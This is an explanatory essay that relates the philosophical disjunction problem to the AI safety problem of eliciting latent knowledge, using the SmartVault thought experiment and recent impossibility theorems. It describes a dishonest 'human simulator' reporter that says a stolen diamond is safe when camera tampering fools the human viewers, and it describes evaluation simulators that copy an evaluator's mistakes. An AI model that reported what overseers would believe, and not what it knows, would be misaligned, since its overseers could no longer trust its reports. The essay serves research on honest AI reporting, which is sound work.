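# The disjunction problem, asymmetric dependence and the search for an honest AI reporter

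## What are the misrepresentation puzzle and the honest-reporter puzzle?

The disjunction problem is a puzzle in the philosophy of mind about how a thought can be false. Many philosophers hold that a thought is about cows because cows cause it. But a horse on a dark night can cause the same thought. Why does the thought mean "cow", which makes it false, and not "cow or horse on a dark night", which would make it true? Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a puzzle in AI safety about how to train a model to report what it knows, including things its trainers cannot check. The trainers can only grade answers to questions they can judge, and on those questions a model that reports the facts gives the same answers as one that reports what a human would believe.

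### Content and the crude causal theory

Content is what a thought, symbol or answer is about, and it determines when the thought is true or false. For example, the content of the belief that it is raining makes the belief true when it is raining and false when it isn't. Philosophers who work on content often suppose that people think in mental symbols, something like words in the head, and they put a symbol in quotation marks to distinguish it from what it stands for. So "cow" is a symbol, perhaps the firing of a particular group of neurons, and a theory of content has to explain why it means cow.

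The explanation must not assume meaning. Saying that "cow" means cow because people use it to refer to cows is circular, since "refer" already involves the notion being explained. As a minimum standard, Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, required a theory to state a condition under which a symbol represents something, without using any words for meaning or for states such as belief and intention.

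Resemblance is one possible explanation of how thoughts represent things, but Fodor quickly dismisses it. If a thought resembles a tiger, the tiger also resembles the thought, yet the tiger does not represent the thought. Resemblance also can't single out one tiger, since another might look just like it. Causation does better on both counts. It normally runs in one direction, and it can distinguish the tiger that left a set of tracks from another that looks the same.

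Causal theories of content hold that a symbol means what it does because of what causes it to occur. Dennis Stampe and Fred Dretske developed early versions in the 1970s and 1980s. Much of this work took place at the University of Wisconsin, which is why Fodor called his paper "Semantics, Wisconsin Style". On the simplest version, the "crude causal theory", a symbol expresses a property if it is a law that things with that property cause the symbol to occur (Boghossian, *Naturalizing Content*). For example, "cow" means cow because cows cause "cow" to occur.

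An ordinary sense of "means" fits this well, the sense in which smoke means fire and the rings in a stump mean the age of the tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that this sort of meaning leaves no room for falsehood. If smoke in an unspoiled forest means fire, there was a fire. But people can think that there is a fire when there is none, so a causal theory has to start from the kind of meaning smoke has and arrive at a kind that allows mistakes.

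### How a horse on a dark night sinks the theory

A farmer walks past a horse in a field at night, and the symbol "cow" occurs in the farmer's head. Anyone would call this misrepresentation, the occurrence of a symbol with a false content. The example needs an animal that is not a cow, because if a cow had been in the field, the farmer would have been right to think "cow", however bad the light. The literature has many similar examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses a fox mistaken for a dog, and Cohen's *Information and Content* uses an armadillo that triggers "aardvark" on a dark night.

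Under the crude theory, "cow" means whatever causes it. Horses on dark nights cause it, so "cow" means cow or horse on a dark night. The animal in the field is one of those, so the theory implies that the farmer has made no mistake.

A defender might object that one odd night should not count, because the theory concerns regular causes. Fodor considers this reply and calls the exceptions "wild" occurrences of the symbol. On this proposal, "cow" gets its content from its usual cause, and wild occurrences keep that content but are false. But wild occurrences have causes too. Suppose "cow" occurs 100 times in the farmer's head, 97 times because of a cow and 3 times because of a horse in the dark. The disjunction "cow or horse on a dark night" accounts for all 100. If a symbol means whatever it correlates with best, "cow" means the disjunction, and none of its occurrences are wild.

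The crude theory can't exclude horses from the meaning of "cow" on the grounds that the route from horses to "cow" is unreliable. *Covariance II*, a book chapter on Fodor's theory, points out that the route becomes reliable when described more fully, since this horse, at this distance, in this light, would set off "cow" every time. Some mistakes are also perfectly regular. If a person takes every shrew for a mouse, the crude theory has to count shrews as part of what that person's "mouse" means. Under the theory, any evidence that a symbol has been misapplied becomes evidence that its content was misdescribed.

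The disjunction problem is to explain why a symbol that both As and Bs cause means "A", and is in error when a B causes it, instead of meaning "A or B". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Fodor's 1984 paper gave the problem its best-known form, but Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, trace its essence to work by Dretske from 1983. They add that a theory may allow that a few kinds of belief are never false, but goes too far if it implies that no belief can be false.

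The problem can also arise without error. Boghossian notes that one thought can cause another, as when thinking about platypuses leads someone to think about cows. The person has made no mistake, but the crude theory must still include thoughts about platypuses in the content of "cow".

Fodor doubts that the problem can be solved by the obvious repair, which is to count only what causes the symbol in good conditions, in daylight and at close range. This removes the horse from the list of causes. But even if "cow" means cow in daylight, the farmer's thought occurred at night, and the theory must still explain why the symbol keeps its daytime meaning in the dark. The theory must also specify which conditions are good without presupposing what "cow" means, since good conditions for recognising cows are presumably those in which "cow" comes out true.

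Fodor still thought some kind of causal theory was the best hope available, and by 1987 he had proposed his own, asymmetric dependence. On this theory, horses cause "cow" only because cows do, and not the other way round.

### The SmartVault

The second puzzle comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagine a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. It has many sensors and actuators, the devices that move things in the building. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a clever robbery, so an AI operates them.

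The central part of this AI is the predictor. It takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault might carry out, and forecasts what the camera will show next. Humans watch forecast videos and judge whether the outcome is good. A model learns to predict those judgements, and a search procedure looks for actions whose forecast would get a high rating.

The weak point is that the humans judge a video. Some sequences of actions keep the diamond safe. Others lose it and leave a convincing fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. If the deception is good enough, the videos of the safe diamond and the lost one look alike, and the humans rate them the same. Christiano and colleagues accept that more cameras would help for a while, but a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat those too. They also dislike the idea of owners adding more and more sensors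 to protect a diamond from their own security system.

Christiano and colleagues look to the predictor instead. If an action sequence will lead to tampering, the predictor has to account for the tampering to forecast correctly what the camera will show afterwards. The information about the tampering is therefore in its latent state, the internal values it computes on the way to a forecast. So they propose adding a reporter, a component that reads the latent state and learns to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An honest "no" would be enough for the owner to reject the plan, even if nobody understood how the tampering worked.

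To train the reporter, humans need questions whose answers they are sure of. One way to get them is to let a weak AI run the vault. It may interfere with the sensors, but so clumsily that anyone watching can tell. The humans hope a reporter that learns to answer correctly in these easy cases will still do so when a stronger AI does things no human can follow.

Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure of this hope only when the model understands the question, the answer is plainly wrong about something concrete, and the model knows better. The last condition is most likely to hold when a model correctly forecasts an event's effects while denying that the event happened. They are not worried about a reporter that answers wrongly because the predictor itself doesn't know the answer.

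### Two reporters that both pass

To show how the hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a network of variables, or nodes, with arrows marking which variables depend on which and probabilities attached to those dependencies. Given the values of some nodes, one can calculate the probabilities of the others' values. The predictor fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and for the actions, computes probabilities for everything else, and reads off the second part of the video. The humans also reason with a Bayes net, but a different one. A real neural network would be messier. Christiano and colleagues reply that a predictor could work this way, at least in part, and that a training method meant to be safe in the worst case should not fail when it does.

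The reporter that Christiano and colleagues want translates from the predictor's net to the human net. Suppose the human net has a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor has a node for every point in space, whose value is what is there. The reporter can go through the points, find the diamond, and set the human node accordingly. It does the same for the other human nodes and then answers the question from them. They call this reporter the direct translator. It is the honest reporter because its answers give what the predictor's state implies about the world.

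The other reporter, the human simulator, ignores most of what the predictor has worked out. It takes only the first part of the video, the actions and the forecast of the second part, runs the human's own reasoning on them, and sets the human nodes to whatever a person would conclude. It reports that the diamond is safe whenever a human viewer would think so, even if the predictor's nodes represent the diamond as being in a robber's pack.

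In the easy cases the human viewer is right, so the two reporters agree on every answer and both earn perfect marks. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The human simulator gets full marks without doing that mapping.

Researchers still frame the problem this way. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes a method for training language models under varying standards of oversight, explains ELK using the same pair of reporters. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues define ELK as the problem of training an AI agent to report its beliefs honestly, and prove that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee success.

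### A toy model

The SmartVault can be cut down to three statements, each true or false in any given case:

- D: the diamond is there.
- T: someone or something has tampered with the camera in a way that no viewer can detect, so that it shows a diamond regardless.
- V: the screen shows a diamond.

V holds exactly when D or T holds. The predictor has an internal variable for each of the three, and we assume for simplicity that it always sets them correctly. The question is always "Is the diamond there?" The honest reporter answers "yes" when D holds. The human simulator answers "yes" when V holds, because a person who sees a diamond on the screen and no sign of tampering will believe that the diamond is there.

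| D (diamond there) | T (undetectable tampering) | V (screen shows diamond) | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | yes | yes |
| false | false | false | no | no |
| true | true | true | yes | yes |
| false | true | true | no | **yes** |

The reporters part company only in the last row, where there is tampering and no diamond.

If none of 1,000 training cases involves undetectable tampering, T is false in all of them, so V is true exactly when D is. A reporter that answers according to D and one that answers according to V therefore both score 100%, regardless of how many of the cases have a diamond.

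Then a stronger AI takes over the vault, and 100 new cases come in. In 10 of them T holds and D does not. The honest reporter answers "no" in those 10 and scores 100%. The human simulator answers "yes" in those 10, gets the other 90 right, and scores 90%. Each time it errs, it tells the owner that a missing diamond is safe. It never reports a present diamond as missing, because V is true whenever D is.

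Those scores measure the answers against the facts. If people who had seen only the screen marked the answers instead, they would think all 10 absent diamonds were present, so the human simulator would score 100% and the honest reporter 90%.

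## Why do the training cases not settle which reporter was learned?

Two reporters can give the same answers in every training case and different answers elsewhere. To state this exactly, let X be the set of all situations a reporter might face, and let S be the smaller set that appears in training. Suppose reporters f and g meet two conditions:

- f(x) = g(x) for every x in S.
- f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one x in X that is outside S.

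f and g then fit the training data equally well, so nobody can tell from the data which one training produced. This problem is called reporter non-identifiability.

More training cases of the same kind would not settle which reporter was learned, whereas polling more voters does reduce uncertainty about an election. In the vault example, the honest reporter and the human simulator give the same answers whenever there is no undetectable tampering, so even a million more such cases would not distinguish them.

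The toy model has four possible states of the world, and its training set covers only the two without tampering. A reporter can answer "yes" or "no" in each of the other two and still get every training case right, so four different reporters fit the data. The honest reporter and the human simulator are two of them. A third answers "no" whenever there is tampering, whether or not the diamond is still there. A fourth gives the wrong answer whenever there is tampering.

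A real network could learn far more functions than four, but many of them are too contrived to worry about. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, in which case it says "banana". They expect ordinary regularisation, which discourages needlessly complicated solutions, to exclude it. The human simulator is harder to dismiss because a human watched the videos and wrote the labels, and the simulator imitates that process.

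### Wrong labels and perfect labels

Suppose one of 1,000 training cases involves undetectable tampering. The diamond is gone, but the labeller sees it on the screen and writes "yes". The human simulator also answers "yes" and matches all 1,000 labels, while the honest reporter answers "no" and matches 999. Training adjusts the reporter to match the labels, so this one mistake favours the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues point out that any systematic error has this effect, because the human simulator can copy it.

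Random labelling errors are less harmful. If the labeller hits the wrong key in 10 cases with no pattern, neither reporter can predict which 10, so the errors lower both reporters' scores by the same amount.

Christiano and colleagues say that some writers regard systematic errors as the main obstacle to training an honest reporter, but are more hopeful themselves. A training method that already leaned towards the honest reporter could tolerate a few bad labels. For example, a method that needed only 10,000 cases to learn it could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. They also suggest training an AI critic to point out how a labeller might be wrong, so that the labeller can decline to judge doubtful cases.

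But getting rid of every error only produces a tie, and Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which of the two reporters gradient descent would find. (Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network. It changes the network's parameters in small steps, each of which reduces the error on the training data.)

One way to distinguish the two reporters is to add training cases that fool a viewer but not the labeller. Christiano and colleagues imagine a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to trick the people watching, and then labels the results. Suppose a human could find 100 weaknesses in the camera's software by searching for them. The operator exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the case wrong, while the honest reporter gets it right.

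A better simulator can pass this test too. It reasons like a tireless human who checks for all 100 weaknesses, so it notices number 9. It would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human knows, such as corrupting the computer's memory through some obscure property of transistors, but the operator could not have put that attack in the training set. Christiano and colleagues also consider operators who have learned new science with the help of AI, but the vault's AI may still know things that those operators do not. The new data therefore rule out one human simulator but do not distinguish the honest reporter from a better simulator.

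### Dretske's learning period

The idea that training can determine what a system's responses are about is older than ELK. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) summarised one version, from a book published two years earlier. In this theory, a signal carries the information that something is a bird only if, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, the probability that it is a bird is 1. Information in this sense is never false, so the theory needs something more to explain false beliefs.

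Dretske explains error by the job a symbol has. A blue patch on a map means water because mapmakers use blue to carry information about water. If a careless mapmaker puts a blue patch on dry land, it still means water, and the map is wrong. Dretske thinks structures in the brain acquire their jobs through learning, without anyone assigning them. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, with feedback, until something in the child's head responds consistently to birds. If the child later sees an airplane and says "bird", the structure that developed to carry information about birds has responded to something else, so the child has a false belief.

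Fodor called this move "ingenious but hopeless". One objection is that there is no moment when learning ends and a person starts to use a symbol in earnest. Another is that the theory applies only to learned symbols, so it cannot explain how an innate representation could be false.

The main objection would remain even if training had a clear end. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a student learns a symbol for dogs, finishes training, and immediately sees a fox, which triggers the symbol. The theory is supposed to count this as a mistake. But if the fox had appeared just before training ended, it would have triggered the symbol then too. So the student may equally well have learned a symbol for "dog or fox", in which case the student's thought on seeing the fox is true.

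Fodor argues that a fox matters even if it never appeared during training, because Dretske also counts causes that never occurred. Suppose a planet has both H2O and XYZ, an imaginary liquid that looks and behaves like water but is not H2O, and someone there learns "water" only from samples of XYZ. According to Fodor, Dretske accepts that this person's "water" means "H2O or XYZ", because H2O would also have caused the symbol. By the same reasoning, a symbol learned from dogs means "dog or fox" if foxes would also have caused it.

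In one of Dretske's own examples, a child learns "water" from samples that all contain oxygen atoms. Why doesn't the child's concept mean "contains oxygen"? Dretske suggests testing the child on other things that contain oxygen, such as rust and air. The child does not call them water, which shows that the child had not learned to respond to oxygen. This is a good way to rule out oxygen, but it doesn't help with the fox, because the symbol does occur when the graduate is tested on a fox.

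Fodor considers one more reply, that the teacher would have corrected the student for responding to the fox. He thinks neither he nor Dretske can accept it. Dretske's theory was that content depends on how symbols correlate with the world, but this reply makes it depend on what the teacher intends to reward. Fodor's own ban on explaining content in terms of content also rules the reply out, because an intention already has content.

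### The same objection in the vault

Suppose a trained reporter answers "yes" when the diamond is gone and nobody can detect the tampering. If this case had been in the training set, the labeller would have seen a diamond on the screen and written "yes" too. The training therefore fits two interpretations equally well. The reporter may have learned to report whether the diamond is there, as the owner wants to say, in which case it has made a mistake. Or it may have learned to report whether "the diamond is there or someone has faked the picture", which in the toy model is D or T, in which case its answer is correct.

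The reply about the teacher is even weaker here. A teacher who recognised the fox would have corrected the student, but in the tampered case the labeller would have wrongly approved the human simulator's answer and corrected the honest reporter's. An engineer need not share Fodor's worry about appealing to intentions, and can say that the owner wanted a reporter that tracks the diamond. But the training process has access to the labels, not to what the owner wanted.

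### Why perfect feedback is not enough

Friedl and colleagues turned this kind of argument into theorems in June 2026. They describe training with causal influence diagrams, which resemble Bayes nets but have extra nodes for an agent's decisions and for the reward, or utility, it receives. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when making it.

The toy vault can be drawn as such a diagram. D and T have arrows to V, since the diamond and the tampering determine what the screen shows. The reporter's answer is a decision, with arrows from everything the reporter can read in the predictor. An evaluator sees V and reaches a verdict. The reporter gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the verdict and 0 if it doesn't. D can affect the verdict only through V, because the evaluator can't see the diamond directly.

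Changes in the world also appear in the diagram as changes in the probabilities, while the arrows stay the same. The probability of T is 0 in training and rises when a stronger AI takes over the vault. Friedl and colleagues call each such setting of the probabilities a distribution. An agent is "robustly capable" on a set of distributions if it earns the highest possible expected reward on each one.

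They then define a training environment as having *goal-environment ambiguity* between two goals if, on every training distribution, exactly the same policies are best for both. A policy is a rule that gives an answer for each input. In the vault, one goal is to match D and the other is to match V. As long as T is always false, a policy that matches one perfectly also matches the other perfectly.

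Lemma 1 covers training strategies that could produce any of the agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions. Suppose the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a second goal, and that on some other distribution every policy that is best for the second goal does very badly on the intended goal. Then the strategy may produce an agent that pursues the second goal.

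The proof uses an agent that pursues the second goal perfectly on every distribution. On the training distributions, whatever is best for the second goal is also best for the intended goal, so this agent is robustly capable there and the strategy may produce it. On the other distribution, it does very badly at the intended goal. In the vault, every diamond could be missing and every camera could show a fake on that distribution. An agent that matches V would then get every answer wrong while still matching V as well as ever. Machine learning researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

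Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to ELK. If the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but makes some on another, a strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator would judge correct. This generalizes the human simulator, since the evaluator need not be a person.

To prove the theorem, Friedl and colleagues compare two goals. One rewards the answer most likely to be true, given what the agent can observe, and the other rewards agreement with the evaluator. If the evaluator is always right in training, the same policies are best for both goals, so the environment is ambiguous between them. The two goals reward different answers on the distribution where the evaluator errs, and the theorem then follows from Lemma 1.

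Friedl and colleagues describe a less fanciful case, in which a model learns to say whether code is correct. A human engineer supplies the labels, and every label is right. The model might learn to predict whether code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. These predictions would differ only on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

### When the evaluator's mistakes are predictable

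If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, the training cases can fit a dishonest reporter better than an honest one. Friedl and colleagues call mistakes *learnable* when, given everything the agent can observe, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. According to their Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator.

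Suppose that in one recognisable kind of case the diamond is missing 90% of the time, but the evaluator says "yes" 80% of the time. Answering "yes" in these cases has an expected reward of 0.8 and answering "no" has an expected reward of 0.2, so a robustly capable agent answers "yes". The second half of the proof shows that the agent doesn't believe this answer. It uses an earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent which performs well enough across many changes in its environment must have learned an accurate causal model of that environment. Such an agent's best guess is that the diamond is missing.

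Now suppose the evaluator knows the truth but gives the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time. If the diamond is missing in 90% of cases, the verdict is "no" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. "No" is still the better answer, so these errors give the agent no reason to be dishonest.

Theorem 5.1 is compatible with the view that training can tolerate a few bad labels. The theorem concerns robustly capable agents, which earn the highest possible reward, and an honest reporter that loses one mark in 1,000 does not. A real training process might still stop at the honest reporter, especially if it favoured that reporter for other reasons. The proof shows that the agent gives dishonest answers where the evaluator's mistakes are learnable, and Friedl and colleagues call an agent dishonest if it gives even one dishonest answer. The proof therefore does not rule out an agent that copies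 those mistakes but answers honestly in unfamiliar situations outside training.

### What the theorems assume and what they leave open

The most important assumption in Theorem 5.2 is indifference. Friedl and colleagues define a strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either one. Given this assumption, it is not very surprising that the strategy may produce the wrong agent. The theorem adds that this danger remains even when the labels are perfect, but it doesn't give the probability of a bad outcome. A training method that always produces honest reporters would still count as indifferent if its developers had no way of knowing that it does.

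The theorems also assume that the human and the AI describe the world with the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. The impossibility result therefore holds even when there is no need to translate between the predictor's Bayes net and the human's. Friedl and colleagues say that without this assumption, even defining the goal may be hard, because it is unclear what an honest answer would be to a question about something that isn't in the AI's model of the world.

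Theorem 5.1 inherits further conditions from the result by Richens and Everitt. The best policy must depend on the distribution, and the agent's answer must not change the world in a way that affects its reward. Even then, the theorem covers only "almost all" such environments.

Economists can design rules that reward honesty, but Friedl and colleagues explain why this is not enough to solve the problem. In a Vickrey auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, and each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. The auction rules take the bidders' goals as given and make honesty profitable on that occasion. Training, however, shapes the reporter's goals, and the reporter has to stay honest after training, when nobody is rewarding its answers.

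Lemma 1 and Theorem 5.2 would not apply to a training strategy that developers knew could not produce the evaluation simulator. Making that outcome unlikely would not be enough. Theorem 5.1 does not rely on indifference, so it would still hold wherever the evaluator made learnable mistakes in training. Friedl and colleagues let developers change a model's architecture and training algorithm, so their framework permits attempts to rule out the evaluation simulator. A developer might try a penalty on the reporter's structure that falls more heavily on the human simulator. Friedl and colleagues also suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, to provide feedback during training. Two reporters that give identical answers in every training case may still compute them differently.

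## How far are the two puzzles the same?

The farmer who thinks "cow" in front of a horse and the reporter that answers "yes" when asked whether a missing diamond is still there go wrong in similar ways. Most parts of one puzzle have a counterpart in the other.

| Misrepresentation puzzle | Honest-reporter puzzle |
|---|---|
| the symbol "cow" | the answer "yes" to "Is the diamond there?" |
| a cow | a diamond in the vault (D) |
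| a horse on a dark night | undetectable tampering and no diamond (T without D) |
| "cow or horse on a dark night" | "diamond or undetectable tampering" (D or T) |
| good light, when only cows cause "cow" | training, when T is always false |

Philosophers of machine learning also discuss the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that any theory of representation must address it. One influential answer, teleosemantics, bases a state's content on its function, and its best-known versions trace functions to evolution. Language models did not evolve, so applying teleosemantics to them requires another source of functions.

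### From a disjunction to a picture

"Cow or horse on a dark night" is an odd thing to think. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, similarly note that if a frog snaps at both flies and BB pellets because it can't tell them apart, it sounds absurd to say it thinks "fly or pellet". But they think the "or" is a distraction. If every small dark object around the frog is a fly or a pellet, one can ask instead why the frog's state means "fly" and not "small dark object", and that question is just as hard.

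"Diamond or undetectable tampering" also has a simpler description. In the toy model, D or T holds exactly when the screen shows a diamond (V), which is exactly when a human viewer would believe there is one. So a reporter that says "yes" exactly when D or T holds is tracking human opinion, which is a natural thing to track. Christiano and colleagues describe this reporter's answers as what a human *would* believe, and the honest reporter's as what a human *should* believe.

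This description also makes the reporter puzzle a distality problem, which is the problem of explaining why a symbol means a distant object and not a nearer link in the causal chain. For example, when a snake causes a pattern on the retina and the pattern causes a thought, we need to explain why the thought is about the snake and not the pattern. In the vault, the diamond causes a picture on the screen, and the picture causes the viewer's belief. The owner wants the reporter's "yes" to be about the diamond, but it could equally well be about the picture.

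### Why probabilities do not solve both problems

A theory of content therefore has to solve the disjunction problem and the distality problem together. Roche and Sober investigated whether "purely probabilistic" theories could do this. These theories determine a symbol's content using only a list of its possible causes and the probabilities relating those causes to the symbol.

To state the disjunction problem for the farmer, let B be the proposition that "cow" occurs in the farmer's head, X that a cow is there, and Y that a horse on a dark night is there. The candidate contents are X, Y and "X or Y". The probabilities must meet two conditions:

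- 1 > Pr(X or Y) > Pr(X and Y) = 0. The two causes never occur together, and sometimes neither occurs.
- Pr(B and X) > 0 and Pr(B and Y) > 0. The symbol sometimes occurs with each of them.

A theory can handle the disjunction problem if, for at least one set of probabilities that meets these conditions, it implies that the symbol means X, and neither Y nor "X or Y".

The distality problem concerns a chain of causes. Suppose someone opens a gate, which lets a cow into the field, which produces an image on the farmer's retina, which sets off "cow". Each event raises the probability of the later ones. Each of the middle events also *screens off* what came before it from what comes after. In general, Q screens off P from R when

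- Pr(R given Q and P) = Pr(R given Q), and
- Pr(R given not-Q and P) = Pr(R given not-Q).

Once we know whether the image is on the retina, learning that a cow is there does not change the probability that "cow" occurs. A theory can handle the distality problem if, for at least one set of probabilities of this kind, it implies that the symbol means the cow and not the image or the opening of the gate.

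Roche and Sober consider eight basic theories, two of which are equivalent. The table below lists five of the eight, where a "rival" is any other candidate content.

| Theory | The symbol means X if and only if | Disjunction problem | Distality problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Pr(X given B) = 1 | fails | fails |
| T2 | Pr(B given X) = 1 | can handle | fails |
| T5 | Pr(X given B) is higher than for any rival | fails | can handle |
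| T6 | Pr(B given X) is higher than for any rival | can handle | fails |
| T7 | Pr(X given B) − Pr(X) is higher than for any rival | can handle | fails |

On T5, a symbol means whatever is most likely to be there when the symbol occurs. In the earlier example, cows cause 97 of 100 occurrences of "cow", so the probability of a cow given the symbol is 0.97. The probability of "cow or horse on a dark night" is 1, so T5 selects the disjunctive meaning, as it always does in such cases.

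T6 reverses the direction, so a symbol means whatever makes the symbol most likely. Suppose a cow sets off "cow" 86% of the time and a horse on a dark night sets it off 10% of the time. The figure for "cow or horse on a dark night" must lie between the two, so "cow" means cow.

But T6 wrongly implies that "cow" means a cow-shaped image on the retina rather than a cow. Suppose "cow" occurs 95% of the time when there is such an image and 5% of the time when there isn't, and that a cow produces one 90% of the time. The probability of "cow" given a cow is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, which is less than the 0.95 given an image. Changing the numbers doesn't help, because the cow affects the symbol only through the image and doesn't always produce one.

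T5 can handle the distality problem in some cases. In Roche and Sober's example, the probability of the right content given the symbol is 0.676, compared with 0.637 for the more distant cause and 0.632 for the nearer one. This is possible because the symbol often occurs without its nearest cause.

None of the 240 hybrid theories that Roche and Sober considered can handle both problems. They combined the basic theories in every possible way, joining their conditions with "and" in 120 hybrids and with "or" in the other 120. Even combining T5 and T6 fails, though each succeeds where the other doesn't. If a content has to satisfy both, the cow is excluded because it loses to the disjunction on T5. If satisfying either is enough, the disjunction is allowed because it satisfies T5.

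Roche and Sober found one purely probabilistic theory outside this group that can handle both problems. It is like T7 but squares the probabilities, comparing Pr(X given B)² − Pr(X)² across the candidates. They admit that this measure is strange and see no good reason for squaring. The theory also fails if we add the condition that X and Y each raise the probability of the symbol, as cows and horses on dark nights presumably do. Even without that condition, passing would show little, because a theory only has to give the right answer for one set of probabilities, however unrealistic.

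The two problems also interfere with each other outside purely probabilistic theories. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* discusses Schulte's proposal that perceptual states are about distant objects only if a constancy mechanism produces them. Such a mechanism keeps, say, the apparent size of a snake steady while its image on the retina grows. Schulte had to add a further condition to handle a disjunction problem, and the article criticises that condition as ad hoc.

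Roche and Sober's result does not directly refute Fodor's theory, because asymmetric dependence concerns whether one causal law would survive if another were broken, and probabilities alone do not settle that. The result is some reason to look at theories like Fodor's, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a separate objection that Fodor's theory favours the sensory image of a dog over the dog itself as the thing represented.

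### Probabilities in the vault

Purely probabilistic theories do better in the vault than one might expect, provided the probabilities cover tampered cases. Suppose there are 100 cases after the stronger AI takes over, and the diamond is there in 60, visibly missing in 30, and missing behind a faked picture in 10. Then Pr(D) = 0.6 and Pr(V) = 0.7. On T7, the content of "yes" is the proposition whose probability rises most when the reporter says "yes".

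| Reporter | Gain for D | Gain for V | Content of "yes" on T7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reporter | 1 − 0.6 = 0.40 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.30 | the diamond is there |
| Human simulator | 60/70 − 0.6 ≈ 0.26 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.30 | the screen shows a diamond |

T7 gives the intended answer for both reporters because the picture does not screen off the diamond from the honest reporter's answer. When the picture shows a diamond, the honest reporter says "yes" in 60 of 70 cases, but it always says "yes" if the diamond is also there. Its answer can depend on more than the picture because it can read the predictor's variable for the diamond. The human simulator says "yes" in all 70 cases, whether or not the diamond is there. The farmer is like the human simulator in this respect, since cows affect the farmer only through the senses.

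In the training cases, however, D is true exactly when V is. They have the same probability given anything else, so no theory that relies on the training probabilities gives a reason to choose one over the other.

The distality problem also recurs inside the predictor. Suppose the predictor is occasionally wrong about the diamond. The honest reporter's answer follows the predictor's variable, not the diamond itself, so T7 implies that "yes" means "the predictor's diamond variable is set to true". This would trouble a philosopher more than the owner, because the reporter still passes on what the predictor has worked out, which is what the owner wants.

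### Known causes and unknown causes

In the original puzzle, we know all the causal facts about the farmer. Two philosophers could agree on them and still disagree about what "cow" means.

In the reporter puzzle, training could produce either of two causally different systems, and the owner doesn't know which one it has produced. If the owner knew whether the reporter's answers depended on the diamond or only on the picture, they wouldn't need a theory of content to decide whether to use it.

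Roche and Sober draw a related distinction between two questions: what gives a state a certain content, and what counts as evidence that it has that content. The disjunction problem is usually about the first. The owner has to answer the second and also find a way to train a reporter that turns out honest, whereas the philosopher doesn't have to retrain the farmer.

For the question about evidence, Roche and Sober suggest a tool from statistics, the Akaike information criterion (AIC). It estimates how well a model will predict new data, by rewarding fit and penalising complexity:

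AIC = ln Pr(data given the fitted model) − k

Here k is the number of parameters estimated from the data. To connect this to content, they assume for the sake of argument that a state means whatever makes it more likely to occur, with other causes held fixed.

Suppose that in one model, flies cause the frog's neural state, with a single parameter for the strength of the effect. In another, ten retinal patterns cause the state, each with its own parameter. If the data have probability 0.1 on the fitted fly model and 0.9 on the fitted retinal model, the scores are ln 0.1 − 1 ≈ −3.3 and ln 0.9 − 10 ≈ −10.1. The fly model fits worse but scores higher because it has nine fewer parameters. If all ten patterns have the same effect, however, the retinal model needs only one parameter and scores higher, at about −1.1. Roche and Sober think this assumption is less realistic, since different retinal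 patterns usually have different effects.

Simplicity helps the owner less. "The diamond causes 'yes'" and "the picture causes 'yes'" can each be modelled with one parameter, and they fit the training cases equally well, so they get the same AIC score. The owner needs data on how the reporter answers when the picture doesn't match whether the diamond is there. Roche and Sober likewise point out that data on the frog's responses to flies and pellets cannot test whether lumps of coal also set off the neural state.

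A scientist can get the missing data by showing the frog a lump of coal, because the scientist knows more about the coal than the frog does. The vault's owner is in the opposite position, since the predictor may model kinds of tampering that no human could recognise or stage.

The question of what makes a meaning correct still remains. *For ELK truth is mostly a distraction* points out that reporters can find interpretations of the predictor's network that make the teacher's answers "true". The toy model avoids this by stipulating that the predictor has a variable for the diamond. In a real network, someone would have to justify reading a set of internal values as a variable for the diamond, which raises Fodor's question again about the predictor. Demski (2022), in *ELK Thought Dump*, regards ascribing meaning as the central problem of ELK.

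### Dominoes and thunder

Another difference is that the predictor makes forecasts. A cow can cause the thought "cow", but a diamond's presence on its pedestal tomorrow cannot cause a "yes" today. Roche and Sober therefore exclude propositions about the future from the candidate contents.

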